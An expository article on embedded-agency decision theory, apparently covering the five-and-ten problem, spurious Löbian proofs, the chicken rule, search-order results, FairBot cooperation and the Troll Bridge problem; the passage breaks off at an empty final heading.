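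An agent whose limit is too small to complete any relevant proof takes the $10 by default, so giving it more time to think leads to a worse choice.

One reply to the forum post argued instead that the five-and-ten problem doesn't belong to any particular algorithm, and that the real difficulty is to say what the agent could be thinking in a world where it takes the $5. It also conceded that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable" and that one usually has to alter an algorithm to produce it. That seems right. Critch's theorem answers the objection for an agent with a one-sided rule, but agents that weigh proofs on both sides need separate treatment.

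### Default actions and the order of the search

The agent in *Embedded Agency* needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since nothing else in the derivation distinguishes the two bills. If the agent took the $5 by default and needed a proof to take the $10, it would take the $10.

The derivation works for other pairs of actions, as long as the agent considers a payoff lower than the one the non-default action actually yields. Such an agent therefore abandons its default whether the default is better or worse than the alternative.

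A fairer design looks for any proof that gives a payoff for each bill, then takes the bill with the higher payoff. The agent's choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs have a short proof from the universe's program.

But suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The straightforward proof has to work through that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it, because "A = 10 → U = 0" follows from the fact that the agent doesn't take the $10, whatever the universe would have paid. As the calculation gets longer, the straightforward proof grows while the spurious one stays about the same length. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof will be spurious if the universe is hard enough to predict.

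An agent that stops at the first proof has to rule out earlier rival proofs before it can prove line 1, so the objection from the forum post applies again, and the derivation no longer shows that such an agent must take the $5. The agent could still take it, because if it finds a spurious proof first, it will act on that proof, which makes its conclusion true.

### Where the problem came from

The first agent of this kind appeared in Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The post built on Vladimir Nesov's idea of ambient control, which built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). It describes a deterministic world program that calls a deterministic agent program. The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, that if it returns a certain action, the world returns a certain payoff. It then returns the action with the largest payoff it found.

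Slepnev tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a box only if the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. The agent easily proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one.

The agent works even though at most one of its conditionals has a true "if" part, and a reader's comment explains why. Suppose PA could prove, within the limit, that the agent won't take some action. With a few more lines, PA could then prove that the action yields any amount, including more than every other payoff. The agent would take the action, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists within the limit.

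This protection comes from the rule of taking the largest payoff found. It could fail if the search is too short to reach the straightforward proof for some action, because the agent might then find only a spurious low payoff for that action.

Another reader anticipated a problem with an agent that relies on a separate module to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the module gives 99% probability to both "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, and both statements are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1. Scoring the module on how much probability it gives to false statements would not reveal the problem. Someone replied that such a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

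### The malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and Nesov and the LessWrong user orthonormal asked for a formal example. Slepnev gave one in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

In this example, the agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it. If the proof is valid and establishes that some action pays u and that every alternative pays at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do by its own means, which may be excellent. The universe pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Q searches for a proof of one sentence, X:

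(A = 1 → U = 5) and (A ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5)

If X has a proof, Q finds it and passes it to the agent. The agent checks the proof, finds no error and takes action 1. The payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is vacuously true because A is 1. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q's search therefore succeeds, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

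Slepnev's first attempt failed because it required a proof about what the agent does when given that very proof, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. In the working version, the sentence refers to the program Q, which is short, rather than the proof Q produces.

The example also avoids the objection about rival proofs, because Q ignores every proof except a proof of X. An ordinary searcher would accept the natural proof that action 2 yields 10, and Q is peculiar only in ignoring it. The forum poster could still call Q a strange program, but Q is the adviser, not the agent. The agent accepts any advice, good or bad, that comes with a valid proof.

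Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can lead such an agent to choose arbitrary actions. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that it doesn't matter whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent finds it on its own.

Slepnev worried more that a designer might build a bad searcher by accident. The seemingly harmless choice to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs can put a spurious proof first when the better action leads to a long calculation. The agent's choice alone might not reveal this fault. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0, taking action 1 is correct, but the agent may take it because of a spurious proof.

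### Which agents are vulnerable

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) compares Slepnev's agent with a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that avoids the problem. Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Slepnev's agent also relies on conditionals about actions it doesn't take, and only those conditionals can be vacuously true.

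Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. Before taking the $5 bill, the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff agent would need a proof of "A = 5 → U ≥ 7". If it then took the bill, A = 5 would be true and U ≥ 7 would be false, so PA would have proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do.

A satisficer is an agent that accepts anything above a fixed threshold. Satisficers avoid the five-and-ten problem, but one with a threshold of $7 has no reason to prefer $100 to $10.

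Maximisers, which look for the best action, are vulnerable because they have to compare actions. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also affects what he calls meliorizers, which keep a fallback action unless they can prove that a particular alternative is better. A meliorizer whose fallback is the $10 can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets 1, and therefore take the $5. The conditional it proved is then vacuously true, because it doesn't take the $10. The agent in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure, which is natural for a cautious machine that keeps to a known plan until it can prove that a change would be an improvement.

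Slepnev's own remedies include the chicken rule, under which an agent at once takes any action that it proves it won't take.

Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it shows that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent should believe about actions it won't take, even when the agent knows everything else. People seem to manage without such an account. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might, if asked about taking the $5, answer "I'd have to be blind". That odd prediction does no harm because it makes the worse option look bad, whereas the agent's odd prediction makes the better option look bad.

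### FairBot and helpful self-fulfilling proofs

Löb's theorem also leads two copies of FairBot to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is better for both than mutual defection. With Critch's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0.

Critch's bounded theorem shows that two FairBots with large enough search limits cooperate. Most people expect them to defect. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is written to cooperate without one, so it seems that both searches will run out and both programs will defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists gave the wrong answer at first, and that he did too.

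Barasz and colleagues prove that two separately written FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves □A → B and □B → A from the programs' code. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem then gives "A and B". An earlier kind of program, which cooperated only with exact copies of itself, would defect against a version with one extra comment in its code.

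FairBot acts on a statement about what its opponent actually does. The statement has no "if" part that could be false, so it can't be vacuously true. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The five-and-ten agent, by contrast, acts on a comparison that includes a claim about an action it doesn't take.

Self-fulfilling proofs can do harm even without a vacuous conditional. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. It looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. Let D be "this program defects against its copy". If D is provable, the program finds the proof and defects, so □D → D, and by Löb's theorem D is provable. With large enough search limits, two copies of this program defect and get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) present counterintuitive results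 about agents that can read each other's programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They count human institutions among such agents, since one company can read another's bylaws.

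## Guards that keep an agent from proving what it will do

The five-and-ten agent takes the $5 because it can prove that it won't take the $10. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a guard against such proofs, now called the chicken rule. If an agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. The name comes from the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If the agent's axioms are sound, it never finds a proof that triggers the rule, so the rule never makes it take an action it has good reason to avoid.

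### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a proof that the rule works. The agent in this model has a provability oracle, an imaginary device that answers in one step whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given sentence. It decides as follows:

1. If PA proves "I will not take a" for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if I take a, I get u". If some action has no such payoff, stop without an answer.
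3. Take the action with the largest payoff found.

In step 1, the agent checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that PA proves it will not take. If PA proved this about any action, the agent would take the first such action, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it proves nothing false, so there is no such proof for any action and step 1 never applies.

The guard also rules out spurious payoffs. PA proves "if I take the $10, I get 10" from the universe's program. If it also proved "if I take the $10, I get 0", it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and no such proof exists. Step 2 therefore finds a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill, and the agent takes the $10. By the same argument, the agent gets $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem.

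The rule also blocks the derivation that led the original agent to the $5. Its first line was "if P has a proof, I take the $5", where P is the statement that the $5 bill pays 5 and the $10 bill pays 0. Under the chicken rule, a proof of P would yield a proof that the agent won't take the $10. If step 1 checks the $10 first, the agent would then take the $10, so PA can no longer prove the first line, and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

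PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, because it can trace every step. This agent, however, relies on the oracle's answer that certain proofs do not exist, and PA cannot confirm that answer. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that PA fails to prove even one would prove PA consistent, which PA can't do. So even if the agent takes the $10, PA does not prove that it does, or that it doesn't take the $5. A stronger system that proves PA sound, such as standard set theory, can prove that the agent takes the $10.

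Slepnev first wrote that the rule's guarantee could fail only if the axioms were inconsistent, then changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The guarantee can also fail when the axioms are consistent but unsound. For example, an agent could use PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system proves that it is itself inconsistent, and therefore that it proves everything, including that the agent won't take whichever action step 1 checks first. So it proves that the rule makes the agent take that first action, and hence that the agent won't take the second. Because the system is in fact consistent, it has no proof that the agent won't take the first action. It does have a proof that the agent won't take the second, so the agent takes the second action regardless of its utility.

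### Searches with a limit

No computer has a provability oracle, but an agent with a limited proof search can use a version of the rule. Suppose the direct proofs, which derive the payoffs from the universe's program, have at most L characters. Before deciding, the agent checks every proof of up to N characters and takes any action that one of them rules out. If PA is sound, no such proof rules out an action. PA can prove what the agent does by tracing the agent's program, but that proof has more than N characters.

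A spurious payoff proof of up to L characters, joined to the direct proof for the same action, would rule the action out in a little over 2L characters. If the check's limit N is somewhat larger than that, the agent finds no spurious payoff among the proofs of up to L characters. For example, if the direct proofs are 1,000 characters long, a limit of somewhat more than 2,000 is enough. However, the designer has to know L, which is hardest when the universe runs a long calculation. A spurious proof is also most likely to be shorter than the direct one in that case.

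*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), a post whose author discovered the rule independently, doesn't fix L in advance. For each action, the agent goes through proofs in order of length until it finds one that establishes a payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action. So any proof that the agent won't take an action must be longer than the shortest proof of a payoff for that action. This blocks payoffs that the agent could derive only by first proving that it won't take the action. It doesn't exclude a shorter spurious proof of some other kind. The post also suggests searching a little further, which makes it even harder to prove that the agent won't take an action.

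### Which payoff the agent tries first

An agent without the chicken rule does not always go wrong. As the previous section explained, an agent that stops at the first proof it finds for each bill can't easily reason from "a proof exists" to "I will find it". Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly what agents do when they know their own search order.

The agent has a provability oracle and, for each action, an ordered list of possible payoffs. It goes down each list, using the oracle to find the first payoff for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and records that payoff. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. It breaks ties in favor of the higher-numbered action, which here is taking the $10 bill.

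In the model, the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and the universe is transparent, meaning that PA proves the true payoff of each action.

Only the first payoff on each list matters, because for each action the agent records either the true payoff, u, or the first payoff it tries, f. PA proves the true payoff, so the agent records either u or a payoff it tried earlier. If it finds a proof of an earlier, different payoff, the two payoffs contradict each other, so PA proves that the agent does not take the action. Every conditional about the action is then vacuously true and provable, including the one for f, which the agent tries first.

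Benson-Tilsen then defines three relations, given here without the adjustments for ties:

- Action b is *above* action a if b's true payoff is higher than a's.
- Action b *dominates* action a if b's true payoff and b's first-tried payoff are both higher than a's first-tried payoff.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and the agent takes it. The proof shows that if the agent took an unsafe action, Löb's theorem would give a proof that it does not take that action, which is impossible if PA is sound.

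The true payoffs are 5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill, so the $10 bill is above the $5 bill. Suppose the agent first tries a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. The $5 bill then dominates the $10 bill, because its true and first-tried payoffs are both 5, which is higher than the 0 tried for the $10 bill. The $5 bill is therefore safe and the $10 bill is not, so the agent takes the $5 bill.

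This is the same loop as in the original problem. The first sentence the agent asks the oracle about for the $10 is "if I take the $10, I get 0". If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the oracle confirms that sentence, and the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent won't take the $10.

If the agent first tries 10 for both bills, the $5 bill no longer dominates the $10 bill, because the $5 bill's true payoff is lower than 10. The $10 bill is safe, and the agent takes it. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 bill could only lead it to record 10 for that bill, which gives it no reason to avoid the bill.

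If the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine ways to choose the two starting points, and two of them go wrong:

| First tried for the $5 bill | First tried for the $10 bill | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0, 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 | $10 |

A designer who knew the actual payoffs could pick a good starting point, but then wouldn't need the agent. Benson-Tilsen's corollary concerns a designer who knows only which actions and payoffs are possible. To guarantee the best result in every universe, the agent must start each list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol ∞ that ranks above all of them.

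Let a be the action whose list starts lowest, and suppose the list starts below some possible payoff y. In a universe where another action b yields y, b dominates a, so the agent never takes a, even if a yields far more than y. Strictly, the argument requires a possible payoff above y. With two actions and only the payoffs 0, 5 and 10, an agent can start at 5 for the action it picks in a tie and at 10 for the other, and still always choose an action with the highest payoff. This exception depends on having no payoff between 5 and 10, so it is of little use in practice.

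Starting with ∞ amounts to the chicken rule. No action yields ∞, so PA can prove "if I take a, I get ∞" only by proving that the agent won't take a. The agent would then record ∞ for a, and would take a or another action with the same record. Either way, PA would have falsely proved that the agent won't take the action it takes. Benson-Tilsen says of the corollary, in nearly these words, that playing chicken is the only way to win.

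### Trying the best outcome first

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that works through outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

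In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, with the payoffs from Critch's example, the agent first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting yields 3, the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates. It finds none, because the copies always act alike. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

This agent has no separate chicken rule, but the order of its search has the same effect. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then either take that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or take another action that PA also proves leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or it finds no spurious proofs.

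In the first case, a spurious proof can be harmless. Suppose the agent first checks whether taking the $10 yields 10. It does, so the agent takes the $10. PA can formalize this reasoning and prove that the agent won't take the $5, so it also proves "if I take the $5, I get 10". This second proof is spurious, but the agent still gets the best outcome.

The spurious sentence matters more to someone who wants to know what the other bill would have paid, because PA proves both that the $5 bill would have paid 5 and that it would have paid 10. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that agents without an explicit chicken step can leave such questions without a usable answer even when they choose well.

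Best-first search is also unreliable for judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three actions, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. The program to be judged always outputs Low. To find the action that would have been best for the program, the algorithm looks for one that provably yields 3. PA proves from the program's code that the program never outputs Med, so PA also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm considers Med before High, it answers Med.

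The chicken rule fails here because the algorithm's answer has no effect on the program. When an agent evaluates itself, answering Med makes it take Med, so a proof that it won't take Med would have a false conclusion. But when the algorithm evaluates a program that always outputs Low, it can answer Med without contradicting the proof that the program won't output Med. The rule therefore protects an agent's own choice but doesn't give a general account of what would follow from an action. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling and doubt that logical implication is the right basis for such an account.

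A third guard replaces exact payoffs with lower bounds. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes an agent that spends a fixed time looking for proofs of "if I take a, I get at least u" and then takes the action with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, a spurious proof that taking one box yields at least 0 is harmless, because a long enough search also finds the proof that it yields at least $1,000,000. If PA is sound, the agent gets at least the amount it has proved for the action it takes, so it takes one box.

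A reader suggested finding upper bounds as well and acting once the actions' payoff ranges no longer overlap. The post's author replied that this brings the problem back. If the agent quickly proves that it won't take one box, it can also prove that the upper and lower bounds for taking one box are both 0, so it takes both boxes. The reader answered that adding the chicken rule would prevent this. Using only lower bounds requires no chicken rule, but it does require a time limit, and the method gives no way to determine how long is enough.

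### Self-ignorance and the temptation to delete the rule

The obvious objection to the chicken rule is that the agent avoids a mistake by making itself harder to understand. Benson-Tilsen calls this "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". The agent cannot prove which of two bills it will take, even though it can answer hard questions in arithmetic.

The rule affects only unconditional statements about what the agent will do, so the agent can still prove the conditional statements it needs. Against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can prove "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates" and "if I defect, my copy defects", but not that it will cooperate. Other agents that use the same axioms can't prove that it will cooperate either, which can leave the agent worse off. For example, FairBot defects against an agent that applies the chicken rule to PA, because FairBot can't prove in PA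 that such an agent will cooperate.

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent that can edit its own code would remove the rule. If PA is sound, the rule never applies, so from outside it looks like unnecessary code. But deleting it could allow the spurious proofs to return. The agent can't prove that the rule will never apply, because that would imply that PA is consistent. As far as it can prove, the rule might one day force it to take a terrible action, which seems like a reason to delete the rule.

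A designer might fear a rule that never applies in theory, because it will apply if the axioms contain a mistake. It then selects an action without regard to its payoff. *Threatening to do the impossible* includes a light-hearted version of the rule for people, who must do anything they conclude they would definitely not do. Anyone who thinks "I would never scream in public" then has to scream, so the post recommends settling on a list of acceptable options first, which seems like sound advice for machines too.

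Another objection is that facts closely tied to the choice might cause the same trouble, but it has force only against agents with limited searches. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and a brain scan proves that it will picture only 5. Taking the $10 would mean picturing 10, which contradicts the scan, so anything follows from "I take the $10". The agent seems to get its spurious payoff without proving which bill it will take. But the habit and the scan together prove that it won't take the $10, and an agent with an oracle would detect this and take the $10. An agent with a limited search might use the contradiction before noticing that it rules out taking the $10.

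The rule is also hard to carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats epsilon-exploration (taking each action at random with a small probability) as the analogous fix. It notes that an agent that makes many decisions may eventually take a disastrous action while exploring.

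### Worlds in which the rule applies

The most interesting objection concerns what the agent's conditionals are about once the spurious ones are gone. It relies on models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Nonstandard models also contain elements greater than every ordinary number. In some of them, one of these elements counts as a proof of a contradiction, so "PA is inconsistent" holds there, although it is false of the ordinary numbers.

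PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models, so it proves "if I take the $5, I get 5" just when the payoff is 5 in every model where the agent takes the $5. Those models are all nonstandard, because in the standard model the agent takes the $10. The chicken rule ensures that such models exist. In them, the agent takes the $5 only because PA "proves" that it won't, which triggers the rule. The agent therefore evaluates any action it won't take by what happens in models where the rule has been triggered.

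This is harmless if the payoff in such a world is the same as in the real one, but not if the payoff depends on what PA proves. Suppose a blue bill always pays 5, and a red bill pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. Any agent that really takes the red bill, such as a program that always takes red, gets 10, because PA is sound and so has not proved that the agent won't take it.

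An agent with the chicken rule takes blue. Let R be "I take the red bill", and write □ for "PA proves", as before. The agent fails because of the sentence R → □¬R, which means that if the agent takes red, PA proves that it doesn't.

1. Suppose that PA proves R → □¬R. Then PA also proves that red pays 0 if the agent takes it.
2. Suppose in addition that the agent takes red. One possibility is that the chicken rule made it do so, which means that □¬R holds.
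3. The other possibility is that the rule did not apply. Then the only payoffs the agent could find were 0 for red and 5 for blue, and it would have taken blue. This contradicts the supposition, so □¬R holds whenever the agent takes red.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if R → □¬R is provable, then R → □¬R. By Löb's theorem, PA proves R → □¬R.

The agent therefore finds a payoff of 0 for red and 5 for blue, and takes blue. An agent that searches from the best outcome down does the same.

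Red pays 10 to whoever takes it, but PA can't prove that, so this universe isn't transparent and Benson-Tilsen's theorem still holds. One might also dismiss the case as rigged, since for any agent someone can invent a problem that punishes only that agent. An agent with stronger axioms can escape the derivation, but someone could then print a red bill that refers to those axioms.

The case is worrying because the agent gets no warning. If a bill paid 10 if and only if PA is consistent, the agent would find no payoff for it and could report that it was stuck. With the red bill, the agent finds exactly one payoff for each option, as it does when everything is working, but the payoff it finds for red is wrong. Troll Bridge is a better-known problem that exposes the same weakness.

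### Substituting a different agent

Another guard replaces the chicken rule by changing the sentences that the agent tries to prove. In the original problem, the universe's program calls the agent's program by name. Suppose it instead takes any program as input. The agent can then compare two altered copies of itself, one that simply returns 5 in this situation and one that returns 10, and look for proofs of how much each would receive.

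The altered copies don't search for proofs before they choose, so Löb's theorem can't turn a proof about them into a reason for their choice. The sentences also have no "if" part that could be false. PA proves the two copies' payoffs, 5 and 10, by running the programs, and if it is consistent, it proves no others. The agent takes the $10 regardless of its default action or search order. The method also gives the right answer about the program that always outputs Low, because we can replace that program with one that outputs High.

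Benson-Tilsen had considered much the same idea and agreed that it evaluates policies correctly, but did not adopt it because substitution leaves out an agent's ability to recognise copies of itself by deduction. Benson-Tilsen wanted to understand agents that have this ability.

Critics of the substitution proposal similarly argue that it amounts to causal decision theory (CDT). Putting an altered agent into the slot changes only the agent's choice and what that choice causes. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor runs its own copy of the agent's code. Changing the program in the slot doesn't affect that copy, so the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, and the agent always calculates that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. It takes both and gets $1,000. Slepnev's agent gets $1,000,000, because PA can prove that the predictor's copy and the agent return the same answer.

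A designer could also give the predictor a slot, and the agent would then take one box. But the designer would have to find every copy of the agent in the universe, including any written in another programming language. An agent that searches for proofs doesn't need the copies identified for it, because a proof of what follows from its action covers the effects of the copies wherever they are. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a main attraction of the approach.

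The proposal's defence is that one can choose what to substitute, and so could use the method with other decision theories. Its first aim was only to let an agent that reasons about itself make very simple decisions correctly. The proposal concedes a problem with an opponent that cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on the opponent's. This opponent defects against an altered copy of the agent that always cooperates and against one that always defects, because neither copy's choice depends on the opponent's. The agent sees defection either way, so it defects too.

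Substitution therefore looks like a good guard for an agent with no copies or predictors in its environment, and for anyone who thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem. It is less useful to people who turned to proofs because they wanted agents to cooperate with copies of themselves.

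## Troll Bridge: a case where the guard itself misleads

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs by keeping it from proving what it will do. In Troll Bridge, an agent with this protection proves that crossing a safe bridge would be a disaster. Sam Eisenstat devised the problem, and Abram Demski presented it in its usual form in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, this means the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and PA is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying put 0. PA is consistent, so a program that simply crosses gets 10.

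### How the agent proves that the bridge will blow up

Demski's agent looks for the best provable outcome first:

```
agent:
    if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10": cross
    if PA proves "if I stay, I get 10": stay
    if PA proves "if I cross, I get 0": cross
    if PA proves "if I stay, I get 0": stay
    otherwise: stay
```

As with the earlier agent that tries the best outcome first, this order acts as a chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent won't cross, the agent would cross.

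PA can't settle whether PA is consistent, so one might expect the agent to find no payoff for crossing. But it does find one. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0. Either payoff contradicts X, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
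3. PA then also proves, vacuously, that crossing pays 10. It can verify that this proof exists and that such a proof makes the agent cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if X has a proof, X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Demski's own write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. Dropping the supposition first, as in line 5, avoids the problem.

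The agent also proves that staying has a payoff of 0. If PA is sound, the agent finds no proof that either action has a higher payoff, so it stays.

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two actions and no troll. The first action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if PA proves that it yields 10, but PA instead proves that it yields 0.

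### A reasonable decision for a bad reason

Demski objects that the agent is certain crossing would blow up the bridge, when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the agent's staying put, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA can't establish that.

Eisenstat traces the error to the step corresponding to line 2, which infers from the agent's crossing what its proof search must have found. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. That works for reconstructing what happened, but not for predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a causal model, one makes that prediction by cutting the links between the action and its causes, then following only its effects. Eisenstat's example shows that nobody yet has a good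 equivalent for logical facts.

Limiting the length of the agent's proofs doesn't help. If Eisenstat's agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, PA can prove, by running the program, that the agent takes the 5. PA therefore proves every conditional of the form "if the agent takes the other action, then X", including that the action yields 10. But any proof that it yields 10 is longer than n characters, while the length of the proof that it yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that short proofs pick out the real consequences of an action, but here the short proof picks out the wrong one.

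### An agent that can take risks

An agent that weighs risks should be able to cross, because it only has to think that PA is probably consistent. Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT). It gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves, 0 to whatever PA refutes, and something in between to everything else. Conditional expected utility is undefined for an action of probability zero, so the agent needs extra clauses:

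1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they tie.

The first two clauses are a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of clause 1, which never happens if PA is sound.

Suppose again that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. X has probability 1, so if P(cross) is above zero, the agent's expected utility for crossing is −10. Staying has utility 0, so clause 3 would have made the agent stay. It must have crossed because of clause 1, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if X has a proof, X is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent is certain that crossing has utility −10, so it stays.

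It would stay even if the explosion cost only a millionth of a unit. Let q be the probability of an explosion if the agent crosses. Crossing is then worth

10 × (1 − q) − 0.000001 × q

which is positive unless q is above about 0.9999999. But the derivation never uses the size of the loss, only the fact that an explosion is worse than staying. It gives q = 1 whatever the agent initially thought about the consistency of PA.

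This is a much more serious failure than the proof-based agent's, because the decision itself is wrong. The agent can't rule out that clause 1 will apply, so it should give that some probability and weigh the risk. Instead, P(cross) is above zero, but all of that probability falls on cases where clause 1 applies, so the agent is certain that if it crosses, P(cross) was zero.

### Four rules and their trolls

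Demski describes a chain of rules that leads from the chicken rule to random exploration, a common way for agents to learn. Each has its own troll:

| The agent takes an action if | The troll blows up the bridge if |
|---|---|
| it proves that it won't take the action | the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent |
| the action has probability 0 | the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0 |
| the action has probability below ε | the agent crosses because P(cross) < ε |
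| a random draw with small probability ε selects it | the agent crosses while exploring, or PA is inconsistent |

Demski doesn't describe the troll for the rule about probabilities below ε, but it follows the same pattern. The rule exists because an agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes, so its estimates for them may be nearly as useless as an undefined value. Random exploration serves much the same purpose, using an outside source of randomness.

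Suppose an exploring agent faces the bridge every day, and PA proves that crossing on Tuesday yields −10. The agent then knows that staying is better, so if it crosses on Tuesday anyway, either it is exploring or PA is inconsistent. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, and Löb's theorem completes the argument as before. In this version, the agent ends up crossing only to explore, and the bridge actually blows up each time, so the agent's experience confirms what it has proved.

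A troll that punishes exploration can also hurt a simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs. Such a learner may never find out that the bridge is safe. But if its initial estimate for crossing is high enough, it crosses on ordinary rounds, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Demski therefore doesn't count this as a true Troll Bridge, in which the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. A troll could also punish every crossing not backed by a record of successful crossings. No agent could start such a record, so refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

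### The comparison with Smoking Lesion

In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both causes cancer and inclines people to smoke. On the usual reading, EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives no reason to abstain, since giving up cigarettes wouldn't remove the lesion.

In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion. An inconsistent PA would prove that crossing pays 10, which would make the agent cross, and the inconsistency would also make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent doesn't cross because crossing would be a symptom of inconsistency. Demski concludes that proof-based agents are closely related to EDT agents. Both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and working out what follows.

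Defenders of EDT answer Smoking Lesion with what *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes as the tickle defense. A person with the lesion feels an urge, or tickle, to smoke. Once they have noticed the urge, they already have evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. At the bridge, the corresponding tickle would be knowledge of whether PA is consistent, which PA can't provide. Demski has often defended EDT against examples of this kind, but he says his defenses don't work against Troll Bridge.

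### Agents that are still working things out

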